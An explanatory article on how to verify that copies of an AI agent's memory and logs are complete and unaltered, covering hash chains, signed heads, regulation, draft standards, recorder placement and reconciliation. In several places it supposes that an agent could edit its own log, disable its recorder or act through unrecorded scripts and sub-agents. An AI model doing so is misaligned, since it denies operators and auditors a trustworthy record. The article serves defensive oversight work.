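# Verifying that copies of an AI agent's memory and logs are complete and unaltered

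## What an agent stores and what a check on a copy can establish

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model repeatedly reads a prompt, calls a tool and uses the result to choose its next action. Agents buy goods, answer customers, edit code and query databases, sometimes over thousands of steps. Each run leaves behind a memory store and a log. The memory store holds entries that the agent writes and later retrieves into its prompt. The log records, in time order, what the agent did and received. Operators, customers, auditors and other agents hold copies of both, and these copies may be their only evidence when they disagree about what an agent did. Verifying a copy means finding out, without relying on the supplier's word, whether anyone has changed it, removed something from it or withheld something.

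Most of the tools for verifying copies of an agent's memory and logs are older than language models. Agents make verification harder because they constantly rewrite their memory, and because the logs often come from the party whose conduct is in question.

### What an agent keeps

A language model retains nothing between calls, so any record of earlier calls has to be in its prompt. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the documentation for a coding agent, describes each session as starting with an empty context window (the text a model can read at once). Instructions written by people and notes the agent has written for itself carry over between sessions. They can be stored as ordinary files. In Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model issues commands to view, create, edit, rename or delete files in one directory, and the developer's application runs them on storage the developer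 controls. A standing instruction tells the model to view this directory before doing anything else. Whoever controls the storage can therefore change what the agent will remember without involving the model.

Other stores are more elaborate. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, surveys running summaries kept in the prompt, databases, libraries of reusable code, and vector indexes, which hold each record as a list of numbers so that a search can find entries of similar meaning. The entries may be retrieved documents, tool results, or rules that the model has distilled from many earlier cases. An entry of the last sort, written by the model from other entries, is a derived memory. Du writes the update of memory as

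M(t+1) = U(M(t), x, a, o, r)

where M(t) is the memory at step t, x the new input, a the action taken, o the feedback from the environment and r any reward. The function U is "*not* a simple append operation": it summarises, merges duplicates, settles contradictions and deletes. So a memory store in perfectly good order loses and rewrites entries all the time, and a missing entry there proves little by itself. A log should only grow.

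What goes into a log varies a great deal. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a recorder, the component that writes log entries, whose entries have eight fields:

- the tool call the model proposed
- the verdicts of any automatic guardrails
- the human approval, with the approver's identity and the time
- the command that actually ran
- its effects
- the sources the agent had consulted
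- the versions of the software
- the other agent, if any, that delegated the task

They leave out the model's reasoning, partly because it differs between models and partly because providers may forbid customers to log it. Common practice requires less. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft from an open-source project that sets formats for monitoring software, requires the names of the operation and the model's provider. Prompts and replies, including tool results, are opt-in, so a log can follow the convention and contain none of the words exchanged between user and model. Where they are recorded, the software may let users filter or shorten them.

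### Why there are copies

People copy an agent's data to back it up or to run several instances of the agent. *Planarian* (2026) takes snapshots of an agent's working environment between tool calls, so that a user or the agent can return to an earlier point after a mistake. *L3M* (2026) lets a user start a new agent from any point in an existing agent's log, and the new agent inherits the transcript up to that point. With Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, several agents can share one store, and developers can export it, restore an earlier version or redact parts of its history.

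Copies of an agent's memory can come to differ without any tampering. *When Child Inherits* (2026) describes an agent that starts a helper and gives it a snapshot of its memory. If the parent later removes a bad entry, the helper still has it and may keep acting on it. An identifier doesn't establish which copy is authoritative either. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) points out that when someone copies an agent's directory to two servers, both copies carry the same identifier.

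Copies are also handed over to auditors, and to customers who want to see what the agent did in their name. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) observes that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle any particular claim about an agent.

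### Hashes, signatures and ledgers

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value called a hash, which is 32 bytes long in the widely used SHA-256. The same data always gives the same hash, changing one character gives an unrelated one, and finding two inputs with the same hash is infeasible. Someone who holds the right hash of a file can therefore test any copy by computing its hash and comparing the two. This helps an auditor only if the original hash arrived by a different route from the copy, or before anyone had a reason to edit the file. Otherwise, a vendor could edit a log, compute a new hash that matches the edited version, and send both.

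A digital signature is made with a private key that the signer keeps. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes. If the vendor signs each entry, the customer cannot forge one in the vendor's name, and the vendor will find it hard to disown one. But the vendor can sign two conflicting versions of the same entry, and both signatures will be valid.

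A shared ledger is an append-only list that several parties each keep a copy of, and a procedure for agreeing on the next entry. Blockchains are the best-known kind. If one party rewrites its copy, that copy no longer matches the others. In a payments ledger, participants can also recompute every balance from the list and apply rules to reject invalid entries. It is far from obvious that either practice would work for agents.

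### A disputed payment

In an invented example, a vendor runs a purchasing agent for a customer that needs forty pumps. In one week the agent writes eight entries to its memory, and the recorder appends each to the log under the same name.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| m0 | Customer's rule: payments above €10,000 need the finance manager's approval |
| m1 | List of approved suppliers, from the customer's database |
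| m2 | Quote from supplier A: 40 pumps for €11,800 |
| m3 | Quote from supplier B: 40 pumps for €13,100 |
| m4 | Order placed with supplier A |
| m5 | Payment of €11,800 to supplier A, with the finance manager's approval |
| m6 | Delivery note: 38 pumps arrived |
| m7 | Agent's own note: supplier A is cheaper but delivers short |

The vendor, the customer and an auditor each hold a copy of the log. The finance manager denies having approved the payment in m5. The auditor was not there and has to work out what the copies can establish.

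### Five claims about a copy

Operators tend to describe their logs in a single phrase. One of the six common claims that Zhao examines is "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." Even with good evidence, Zhao puts "tamper-proof" out of reach, since hashes and signatures can expose a change and cannot prevent one. "Complete" could mean at least two things. It helps to take the phrase apart into claims that can be true or false separately:

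- The entries are unaltered. Each entry in the copy is, character for character, the one the recorder wrote.
- The log has only grown. Any later state of the log begins with the earlier state, in the same order, and adds new entries at the end.
- Every event was captured. Each event that should have reached the record did reach it. This is capture completeness.
- This copy holds every entry. It contains everything the record holds up to a stated size, here eight entries. This is copy completeness.
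- This copy is current. The record has no later state that the holder should have received.

An auditor with perfect copies of only m0 to m4 has unaltered entries but is missing m5. An auditor with all eight entries has a copy that was complete when the log held eight entries, though it may be a month out of date. An agent may legitimately delete entries from a memory store, so the requirement that nothing is removed should apply to a log of the store's changes. A check should establish that this log has only grown and that the store's current contents follow from it.

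Capture completeness is the claim people most easily mistake for the others. Auditing standards for company accounts separate occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event is in the record), and Zhao applies this distinction to agent logs with a constructed example. An agent's log has valid signatures and an unbroken series of hashes, and it lists three emails. The mail gateway, which the agent does not control, recorded four from the agent's account. This mismatch could arise even if nobody changed the log after it was written. Perhaps a member of staff wrote the extra email by hand from that account, the agent used a route that the recorder doesn't cover, or the recorder lost an entry.

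Gaps like this occur in practice. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an unmodified version of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, the agent's software rejected the reply, requested a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model left records that lacked tool calls the model had made. The records looked orderly, and the researchers found the gaps only because they kept a separate record outside the agent's software.

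All five claims can hold even if the content is false. For example, the purchasing agent may have logged an approval that it only inferred, when the finance manager never approved anything. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) acknowledges the same limit for a system that checks whether memory entries refer to real evidence and fit together structurally: such checks "cannot guarantee the semantic correctness or completeness of memory content."

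### How a record goes wrong

Eight kinds of failure cover the ground.

| Failure | In the example | Claim that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Someone adds the words about approval to m5 after the dispute begins | Entries are unaltered |
| Deletion | m5 disappears and the later entries close the gap | The log has only grown, or, if the loss is only in the copy, the copy holds every entry |
| Cut-off end | A copy offered as the full log stops at m4 | The copy holds every entry |
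| Reordering | m5 stands before m4, so the payment seems to precede the order | The log has only grown |
| Insertion | A backdated approval turns up between m4 and m5 | The log has only grown |
| Fork | The vendor shows the customer an m5 with the approval and the auditor an m5 without it | The log has only grown, as one history for everyone |
| Rollback | The vendor presents the genuine state that ended at m4 as today's | The copy is current |
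| Event never recorded | The agent pays a deposit to supplier B and the recorder writes nothing | Every event was captured |

Cutting off the end of a log and rolling the log back to an earlier state can leave the auditor with identical bytes, here entries m0 to m4. The difference is whether the vendor presents them as the full log of eight entries or as the latest state of the log. Both are hard to detect because the beginning of a valid log is itself a valid log. *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening layer for AI agents that design genetic sequences, addresses this by having the verifier store the number of entries and the latest hash separately from the log. Rolling back a memory store does a different kind of harm, because it restores the old versions of entries the agent had corrected, and the agent acts on them.

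Someone who sees only one copy can't detect a fork, since each version is consistent with itself. A fork may also be innocent, as when an agent is started from the middle of another agent's log, which *L3M* allows. The two logs then share a beginning but differ afterward. A fork is deceptive when someone presents both branches as the same log.

### The auditor with a plain file

Suppose the vendor now emails the auditor a text file containing m0 to m7. This is close to normal. Dai and colleagues audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

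The auditor cannot tell from the file whether the entries are unaltered, because an m5 with the approval added last night looks just like an m5 that always had it. File dates do not help, since the vendor's machine sets them. The file contains no earlier state of the log, so the auditor cannot check whether entries have only ever been added. If the agent made a second payment that the recorder missed, the file would be the same. The copy may also be missing entries, since the vendor could have removed m5 and renumbered the rest, and seven entries in sequence would look as complete as eight. The auditor also cannot tell whether a file ending at m7 is today's log or last month's.

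Bindschaedler and colleagues tested part of this by making edits, deletions, reorderings and forks at ten positions in a synthetic log of 10,000 events, then running a verifier over the result. With plain logging in JSON, a common text format, the verifier detected none of the changes. That is almost true by definition, because a plain file contains nothing for a verifier to check the events against.

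Careful reading is an unreliable way to detect alterations. Dai and colleagues made one change in each of 115 agent records. They screened the changes so that a strong model, shown the original and the altered copy side by side, could not identify the altered one more often than chance. One AI model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the untouched ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the untouched ones. Twenty human annotators, with three judging each copy by majority vote, caught 37% of the altered copies. Clumsier alterations would presumably be easier to catch, but a vendor with €11,800 at stake has a strong incentive to alter records skilfully.

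The auditor could ask the customer for its copy. If the two copies differ over m5, at least one is wrong or out of date, but the files don't show which. If they agree, both may come from the same vendor export. If the vendor had sent the auditor a hash of the log on the day the agent wrote m7, before anyone complained, the auditor could hash the file that arrived today and check whether the log, including m5, had changed since then. The deposit to supplier B would still be missing from both that day's log and today's file.

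## Deciding what must be shown, and to whom

The strength of evidence needed to verify a copy depends on who might have falsified it. Evidence can rule out falsification by a suspect only if the suspect could not have produced that evidence or changed it later. Examples are a signature made with someone else's key and a hash that someone else already held. An engineer looking for a bug suspects nobody and needs little evidence, while a regulator may have to suspect everyone who has handled the record.

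### An operator debugging its own agent

Suppose an engineer at the vendor wants to know why the purchasing agent chose supplier A. The vendor holds every key, runs the recorder and stores the log, and the engineer has no reason to distrust colleagues. Most of the possible problems are accidental, such as a crash that loses the last few entries or monitoring software that shortens a long tool result. But the agent could deliberately alter its own log if it has permission to run shell commands and its account can edit the file.

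An engineer debugging an agent most needs a log that records every event, because a missing event can lead them to the wrong fault. In tests by Dai and colleagues, tool calls were missing from SWE-agent's records, which would have misled a developer in this way. The engineer also needs the entries to be unaltered and, when restoring a memory store from a backup, needs to know whether the backup is current. Conflicting copies (forks) hardly matter to an engineer who can read the original.

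Signatures add little in this setting. The recorder should run under an account the agent can't use and keep a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the previous one. It should also store the latest hash and the entry count in a place the agent can't write to.

### A customer checking a vendor

The customer's task is harder because the vendor still holds the keys and runs everything. The vendor can edit m5, the payment entry, recompute every later hash and sign the result again. The vendor's signature therefore doesn't show that today's version is the one the recorder wrote in the week of the purchase.

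The customer therefore needs to receive something before any dispute begins, and a signed head is enough. The head contains the number of entries in the log and one hash that depends on all of them, signed by the vendor. If the vendor sends a head every evening, the customer can file it without reading the log. In a dispute, the vendor has to produce a log that matches every head it has sent. If it changed or dropped m5 after sending a head that covers it, the log won't match. The vendor can still rewrite the day's entries until it sends that evening's head, so a customer who worries about that can ask for heads more often.

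All five claims matter to this customer. Heads support the claims that the entries are unaltered since the last head, that the log has only grown and that the copy holds every entry. They also help to show that the copy is current, provided the customer expects a head each evening and treats a missing one as a fault. They don't help to show capture completeness. For that, the customer has to compare the log with a source outside the vendor's control, such as its own bank statement, which would show the unrecorded deposit to supplier B if the money came from the customer's account. The vendor could also send the auditor a different set of heads, which the customer will discover only by comparing heads with the auditor or by relying on witnesses, independent parties who countersign heads.

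### Two firms in dispute over a delegated action

Suppose the customer also has an agent, which passed the job to the vendor's agent. Each firm has a recorder, a log and a key, and can alter its own log but not the other's. *The EMILIA Protocol* (Schrock, 2026) considers someone who must decide whether to rely on such records, but who may have taken no part in the interaction and may trust neither operator. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) also addresses delegation between agents. Both are drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards.

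An arbitrator needs to see only the parts of the two logs that show what the customer's agent asked for, what limits it set, what the vendor's agent accepted and who approved the payment. The rest can stay private. If the customer signs the request, the vendor signs an acceptance containing the request's hash, and each keeps the other's signature, neither firm can later change the terms or deny the exchange. Without those signatures, the customer's log might show a limit of €10,000 and the vendor's log no limit, and the arbitrator would have no way to tell which was correct.

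A hash may show that the vendor hasn't changed the approval in m5 since the day of the payment, but the finance manager can still deny having given it. A signature over the supplier, the amount and the date, made with a key only the manager holds, would be much better evidence. If the vendor's server does the signing when the manager clicks a button in the vendor's portal, the arbitrator still has to trust the vendor that the manager approved the payment.

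The two firms need a single record of the messages between them that is complete, unaltered and accepted by both. If either side can withdraw permission, they also need to show whether an approval was still in force when it was used, since the vendor might present a genuine approval that the customer had already revoked. The firms' clocks may differ, leaving it unclear whether the revocation came before the payment, and a timestamp from a third party would help to settle that.

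### A regulator after an incident

A regulator is the last to see the record and holds no keys or earlier hashes. The provider and the deployer hold the keys. Under the AI Act, the provider is whoever develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer is whoever uses it. Either might alter the record. Both may also benefit from the same omission, so agreement between their copies is weaker evidence than agreement between parties with opposing interests.

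The European Commission's *Article 73*, which sets out the EU AI Act's rules on serious incidents, gives a provider up to 15 days from learning of an incident to report it. The limit is ten days after a death and two days for a widespread infringement. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not investigate in any way that alters the system and could affect later findings about the cause. The article does not mention logs or memory. An agent that keeps running after an incident will continue to rewrite its memory store as it works, and could destroy the entries that explain the failure even if no one investigates. A snapshot taken immediately, with its hash stored outside the company, would preserve them.

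The regulator needs all five claims, and capture completeness is the hardest to establish because an outsider doesn't know which events to expect. In cases that the EU's AI Office supervises, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) offers some deterrence by providing for fines on operators who answer the Office's requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. But the Office has to notice that an answer is incomplete, which requires an outside party to have held the log's heads since before the incident. Ideally, someone other than the provider or deployer also runs the recorder, or hardware attests to the software that wrote the log.

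### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's logging duties cover only high-risk systems. *Article 12*, in the European Commission's official text, requires these systems to be able to automatically record events "over the lifetime of the system". The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring during use. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

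Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The Spanish AI supervisor reprints the article in its guide to record-keeping (AESIA, 2025). The European Commission's *Article 26* places the same duty on deployers. Each article covers only logs under that party's control. If the vendor hosts the log, the customer may have no copy to keep, so the Act doesn't ensure that a second, independent copy exists. The vendor may also have lawfully deleted the log if a dispute begins after six months.

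None of the three articles requires tamper evidence. A plain text file could satisfy them if it held the right events for long enough. AESIA's guide, which isn't binding, lists integrity and authenticity among the principles for good records. A log that can be silently altered may still be useful as evidence if a bank statement or a supplier's invoice corroborates it, so Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, written by the developer of a log-signing tool, goes too far when it argues that such a log has no value as evidence. It also claims that chained signatures under a key the agent doesn't hold will satisfy the purpose of Article 12, but they would not if the log left out the events that Article 12 covers.

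The July 2026 amendment postponed all three articles. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include employment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Many guides, including Help Net Security's, still give the original date of August 2026. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that buys pumps is probably not high-risk, so its customer would need a contractual right to signed heads.

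### Draft standards

The Act leaves technical detail to standards, and two on logging are in preparation. ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, will define common requirements and a model of the information to record, according to CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry for *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025). Its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was sent to national members for comment and a vote in May 2026 as CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). In June, Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that the ISO document had reached its final draft and that neither standard was finished. The European standard could now move quickly, because key drafts can skip the last formal vote if the first vote is positive, under a decision recorded in ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

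At the IETF, the most detailed proposal for agents is a log format that Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, revised in August. It is an individual submission, which no IETF working group has adopted. Its account of the law is unreliable: it still gives August 2026 as the starting date, and it wrongly states that Article 12 requires conformity with recognised standards. The format itself is concrete. Every record must have these fields:

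| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| record_id | A random identifier |
| timestamp | When the event occurred |
| agent_id, agent_version | The agent and its software version |
| session_id | The run to which the record belongs |
| action_type | Tool call, tool response, decision, delegation, escalation, error or lifecycle event |
| action_detail | Details for that type, such as a tool's name and a hash of its parameters |
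| outcome | Success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated |
| trust_level | From L0, no verified identity, to L4, mutual authentication with continuous monitoring |
| record_phase | Whether the recorder wrote the record before, during or after the action |
| parent_record_id | The identifier of the previous record |
| prev_hash | The hash of the previous record |

The chaining rule is

prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N−1))))

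JCS is a fixed way of writing JSON, so two computers that hash the same record get the same result. "Hex" means the hash is written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The first record of a session has no prev_hash. Signatures, outside timestamps and the name of the component that wrote the record are optional.

These mandatory parts don't support most of the five claims if the vendor is dishonest. If someone edits only m5, the prev_hash in m6 no longer matches, but whoever controls the whole file can recompute m6 and m7 so the chain matches again. Signatures would stop a forger who lacked the key, but Sharif's procedure checks them only where they are present, so the forger could remove them all, rebuild the chain and pass the check. The vendor could also give the customer and the auditor different chains for the same session, and both would verify.

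The chains also don't establish that a copy is complete. Sharif recommends a closing record with a count of the session's entries but doesn't require one, so a log that stops at m4 looks like the log of an agent that crashed. Because each session has its own chain, the vendor could withhold an entire session and the remaining chains would still verify, unless another session referred to it. No field shows that a record is the latest. An outside timestamp proves only that a record existed by a certain time, so later records may still be missing.

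The draft lets an agent at the two lowest trust levels write its own records and recommends an independent recorder at higher levels. Sharif reasons that an independent component "has no incentive to omit or alter records", which is doubtful if the vendor operates it. In high-risk systems, the recorder must also write an entry before any payment or other action that changes something outside the system. This helps make the records complete, because a payment that fails halfway still leaves a trace. However, the recorder itself fills in the field that states whether the entry or the action came first.

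The format bars raw inputs and outputs from the log to protect privacy. The auditor would find only a hash of the payment's parameters in m5 and would have to get the parameters themselves from a separate store, presumably the vendor's. The format also defines no field for an approver's own signature. Sharif recommends putting session hashes in a separate append-only system and having someone other than the agent's operator run the append-only store. A vendor that did both would serve its customer fairly well, but the draft requires neither.

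SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) comes from an IETF working group and was originally for software supply chains. A company signs a statement about a product, and a separate service enters it in an append-only log and returns a receipt that others can check. Two firms could register a delegation this way, but the receipt wouldn't show that they had registered all their delegations. The IETF draft *AGTP-LOG* (2026) adapts ideas from SCITT for agents. The platform that runs the log signs the entries, so the agent cannot forge its own history. The draft leaves the full definition of witnesses to a later revision, and until then it gives little protection to a customer whose vendor runs the platform.

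### The minimum for each setting

Stronger evidence takes little computing time. In Sharif's own benchmarks, hashing and signing took about 2 milliseconds per record, and an outside timestamp took 50 to 200. Finding an outsider willing to hold the hashes for years is probably harder.

| Setting | Who holds the keys | Who might alter the record | Claims that matter most | Minimum sufficient mechanism |
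|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator debugging its own agent | Operator | Nobody on purpose, except perhaps the agent | Every event captured; entries unaltered | Recorder outside the agent's control, hash chain, latest hash and count stored separately |
| Customer checking a vendor | Vendor | Vendor | All five | Signed heads sent to the customer at short intervals and compared with the auditor's, plus the customer's own bank and delivery records |
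| Two firms in dispute | Each firm its own | Either firm, in its own log | Entries unaltered and captured for the exchange; one shared history; permissions current | Request, acceptance and approval signed by the party each one binds, with copies on both sides and an outside timestamp |
| Regulator after an incident | Provider and deployer | Either, or both together | All five, above all every event captured | Heads witnessed or anchored (published where the owner can't change them) before the incident, an independent recorder, and comparison with outside records |

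## Getting every event into the record

The log is the same whether the purchasing agent paid supplier B the deposit without recording it or never paid it. A verifier that has only the log's entries and the hashes and signatures over them therefore needs evidence from outside the log to detect the deposit, whatever hash structure the log uses.

Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes a Python package that writes an agent's actions to a hash-chained file, and notes that the chain can't prove every record was written. Its remedy is a witness that regularly stores the number of records and the latest hash, which exposes later deletions. But the witness counts only records that were written, so it would not detect the missing deposit. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from the goals of their Agent Flight Recorder.

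Capture completeness therefore depends on where the recorder sits and whether the agent can act without passing it.

### Four places for a recorder

To pay the deposit, the model writes a tool call as text. The agent's software turns the text into a function call, the function requests a network connection from the operating system, and data travels to the bank. An engineer can attach a recorder at any of these points.

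A recording library inside the agent wraps the functions that the agent's software calls. Halo-record does this with one line of Python, then writes a line for each tool call, model call, data access or approval, with a hash and a redacted summary of each value. A library has access to the most meaningful information, such as the tool's name and the model's reply, but it is the easiest recorder to bypass because it runs in the same process as the agent. An agent that can run shell commands may be able to stop it or edit its file. Bugs in the agent can also leave gaps in the library's record. SWE-agent discarded some model replies before saving them, and a library attached after that step would have missed them too.

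A proxy is a separate program between the agent and its tools. When the agent asks to pay a supplier, for example, the proxy logs the request, forwards it and records the response. The operator can make the proxy hard to bypass by giving it the only copy of the payment key and blocking the agent's other outgoing connections. But if several agents share one credential, the proxy can't identify which of them made a request.

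A kernel-level recorder runs inside the operating system's kernel, which opens files, starts programs and makes connections for all other software. Linux offers auditd, a logging service, and eBPF, which attaches small programs to kernel events. Both can follow a script or sub-agent that the main agent starts on the same machine. But as Zhang observes in *Right to History* (2026), they record operations such as opening a file and can't connect these to an action such as "agent X modified document Y". Anyone with root access (full control of the machine) can also silently edit auditd's plain text logs.

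A network tap copies traffic as it leaves the machine. The agent can't switch the tap off from inside, but encryption usually hides the content. When traffic goes through an approved relay, the tap records only the relay's address.

| Event | Library in the agent | Proxy for tool calls | Kernel-level recorder | Network tap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment through the agent's payment tool | Full request and reply | Full request and reply | A connection | A connection |
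| Payment by a script that connects directly to the bank | At most the script's launch | Nothing | The script's start and its connection | The connection |
| Work by a sub-agent on the same machine | Only if the sub-agent loads the library | Only calls through the proxy | Programs, files and connections | Connections |
| Work by a sub-agent on another machine | Only the call that started it | Only calls through the proxy | Only the connection that started it | Only the connection that started it |
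| Edit to a local file | Only if a wrapped tool makes it | Only if the tool runs behind the proxy | The edit | Nothing |
| Computation inside the model | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

A library can log the reasoning text that some models produce, but that text is also model output and may not show what determined the model's choice.

An auditor gains most by combining recorders that fail in different ways. If the proxy has no record of a payment but the network tap shows a connection to the bank, someone has to explain the connection.

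### PunkGo

PunkGo, the system that Zhang built, gives one component sole authority to write the log. Zhang calls this component a kernel, but it is an ordinary program and not part of the operating system. The agent submits an action, which names the actor, the type of action, the target, the details and the time. PunkGo then takes seven steps:

1. It checks that the actor may perform this type of action on this target.
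2. It calculates the action's cost in "energy", an allowance that limits how much each agent can do.
3. It reserves that amount.
4. It checks the format of the submitted details.
5. It deducts the energy.
6. It appends the entry and updates the Merkle tree.
7. It returns a receipt with the entry's number and hash.

Zhang claims five guarantees. The log only grows, its root always matches its contents, no agent can commit an action outside its permissions, and no agent can spend more energy than it has. The remaining guarantee is completeness:

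if (target(A), type(A)) ∈ W(actor(A)) and the actor has enough energy for A, then L contains an entry for A

Here A is a submitted action, W(actor(A)) is the set of targets and action types open to that actor, and L is the log.

PunkGo's guarantee is much narrower than capture completeness, because PunkGo writes no entry for an action that fails the permission check or exceeds the agent's energy. Zhang tested the guarantee with 20 actions, five of them out of bounds, and PunkGo logged only the other 15, as designed. An auditor would probably want to see the rejected attempts too, since repeated attempts to exceed permissions are a warning sign. Zhang argues that using up energy discourages such attempts. But PunkGo checks permissions before reserving any energy, so a forbidden attempt appears to use none.

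A larger gap is that PunkGo doesn't carry out the actions it records. To log a command, the agent runs it and then submits an exit code and hashes of the input and output. PunkGo checks the hashes' format, but not whether they match real content. If the agent pays supplier B and submits nothing, the guarantee still holds, because it covers only submitted actions. Zhang acknowledges that the log contains what agents claim to have done, and leaves confining the agent to whoever runs it. The paper's claim of a complete record of "every AI agent action" therefore depends on confinement that PunkGo doesn't supply.

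PunkGo can hold certain actions for human approval. Its rules select actions by target and type, not amount, so it could hold every payment but couldn't hold only those above €10,000. PunkGo logs both the request and the human response. This record of who approved what is useful only if the agent can't pay by another route.

The guarantees also assume that PunkGo's own code is correct, that the hardware works and that nobody can find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. Zhang supports the guarantees with proof sketches, not machine-checked proofs. The threat model excludes anyone with root access, who could stop the program and rebuild the whole log. PunkGo is meant for personal computers, whose owners usually have root access, so a third party has little reason to trust the log unless its root hashes are regularly sent to someone other than the owner.

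PunkGo is probably fast enough for one person's agent. On a desktop computer, it took a median of 0.7 milliseconds for a read and about 1.3 milliseconds for other actions, and it handled roughly 400 actions per second. Large logs were a problem because the program reloaded all earlier hashes for each new entry, and Zhang abandoned a test with 100,000 entries.

Zhang suggests using eBPF to check what agents submit against what the operating system did. That would address the main weakness, but Zhang considers matching low-level operations to an agent's actions a separate research problem.

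### What hardware attestation adds

PunkGo's users have to trust that the recorder is running the published code. Hardware attestation can replace some of that trust. Certain processors can encrypt a virtual machine's memory so even the host computer's administrator can't read it. The processor also hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An auditor can compare this hash with the expected recorder's hash. If a vendor had quietly removed payment logging from the recorder, the two hashes would differ.

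TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open specification for records of this kind. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), the security company OPAQUE developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and the Linux Foundation announced in August that it would govern it. A TRACE record links the environment in which an agent ran, the software, the policies applied, the classification of the data and the tools used. It builds on existing internet standards:

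- RFC 9711 gives the format for the signed claims.
- RFC 9334 defines the roles of the machine that supplies evidence, the verifier that checks it and the party that relies on the result.
- A draft from SCITT, the IETF project on signed statements, covers entering the record in an append-only ledger.

Attestation can show which recorder was running, but it can't show that every event reached it. The claim by OPAQUE's chief executive that TRACE can "prove what [agents] actually did" is therefore too strong. A recorder with a bug that drops some tool calls will still produce a valid attestation of the buggy code. The vendor could also run a second copy of the agent on an ordinary server, where it would leave no TRACE record. And a hash of the software at startup doesn't show whether an attacker later exploited a flaw in it.

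Attestation helps more with completeness when it controls access to something the agent needs. Suppose a bank accepts payments from an account only if they are signed with a particular key. Only an attested proxy can get the key, and it logs each payment before signing it. A second copy of the agent that bypasses the proxy then can't pay from that account. If the logging code is sound and nobody has extracted the key, an auditor can conclude that every payment signed with the key passed through that code. The log doesn't cover payments from other accounts.

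### Checks that expose a gap

Even a well-placed recorder can crash or lose data. Four checks make such gaps easier to notice.

Sequence numbers can reveal a lost event only if they are assigned before the event could be lost. If the proxy numbers each request and the log goes from 5 to 7, request 6 is missing. If the recorder assigns numbers only as it writes entries, as in PunkGo, the sequence will be unbroken no matter how many events the recorder failed to receive.

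Regular empty entries, often called heartbeats, show whether an agent is idle or its recorder has stopped. If the recorder writes one every minute, a twenty-minute stoppage leaves an obvious gap. The customer should receive signed heads covering these entries as they are written, because otherwise the vendor could fill the gap afterwards. A working recorder may still be disconnected from one of the tools, so it is worth occasionally sending a harmless test action through each tool and checking that it appears in the log.

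Logging each action before taking it, which Sharif's draft requires in high-risk systems, keeps a crash from leaving an action unrecorded. If a payment's entry has no result, the auditor knows to ask the bank what happened. The payment tool has to refuse any request without a receipt from the recorder. Otherwise, the agent could skip the entry. This means payments stop whenever the log is unavailable.

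Reconciliation compares the log with a record that someone else keeps for their own reasons, such as a bank statement or a model provider's invoice. It is the only one of the four that can reveal an action that bypassed the recorder. Reconciliation is easier if the proxy puts the log entry's identifier in the payment reference, because the auditor can then match payments to entries one by one.

### Eighteen missing model calls

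Suppose that in one month the vendor's log holds 9,412 model calls, while the model provider billed for 9,430. The difference of 18 is only a net figure:

billed − logged = (billed but not logged) − (logged but not billed)

The auditor first has to confirm that both figures cover the same accounts, keys and period, and that both parties mean the same thing by a call. The auditor then gets the provider's list of individual requests and matches it to the log by request identifier. In this invented case, 9,407 calls appear in both records, 23 only on the bill and 5 only in the log. There are therefore 28 discrepancies to explain, although the totals differ by only 18.

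The five calls that appear only in the log are requests that the provider rejected and didn't charge for. Of the 23 that appear only on the bill, 14 are automatic retries. The software that contacts the provider repeated requests after a timeout, at a level below the recorder, so the log shows each request only once. Six more were made just after midnight local time on the first of the next month. The provider closes its month at midnight UTC, two hours later, so the bill includes them but the log puts them in the following month.

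The three remaining calls used the agent's key but came from a process with no recorder, perhaps a sub-agent that a script had started. The auditor should now look for anything else that process did, such as files it changed or payments it made. One of these calls could have led to the deposit, even though they are a tiny fraction of the month's total.

Even if the totals had matched exactly, calls could have been missing from the log, because three unlogged calls and three unbilled ones would cancel out. Matching every request individually would remove that problem, but it would not reveal calls the agent made through another provider, another key or a model running on its own machine. The bill also doesn't show what the agent did with its tools. One model reply may lead to several actions or none, and a script can continue to act without calling the model again. The auditor should get the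 billing figures directly from the provider, because the comparison is worthless if the vendor compiled them from its own log.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

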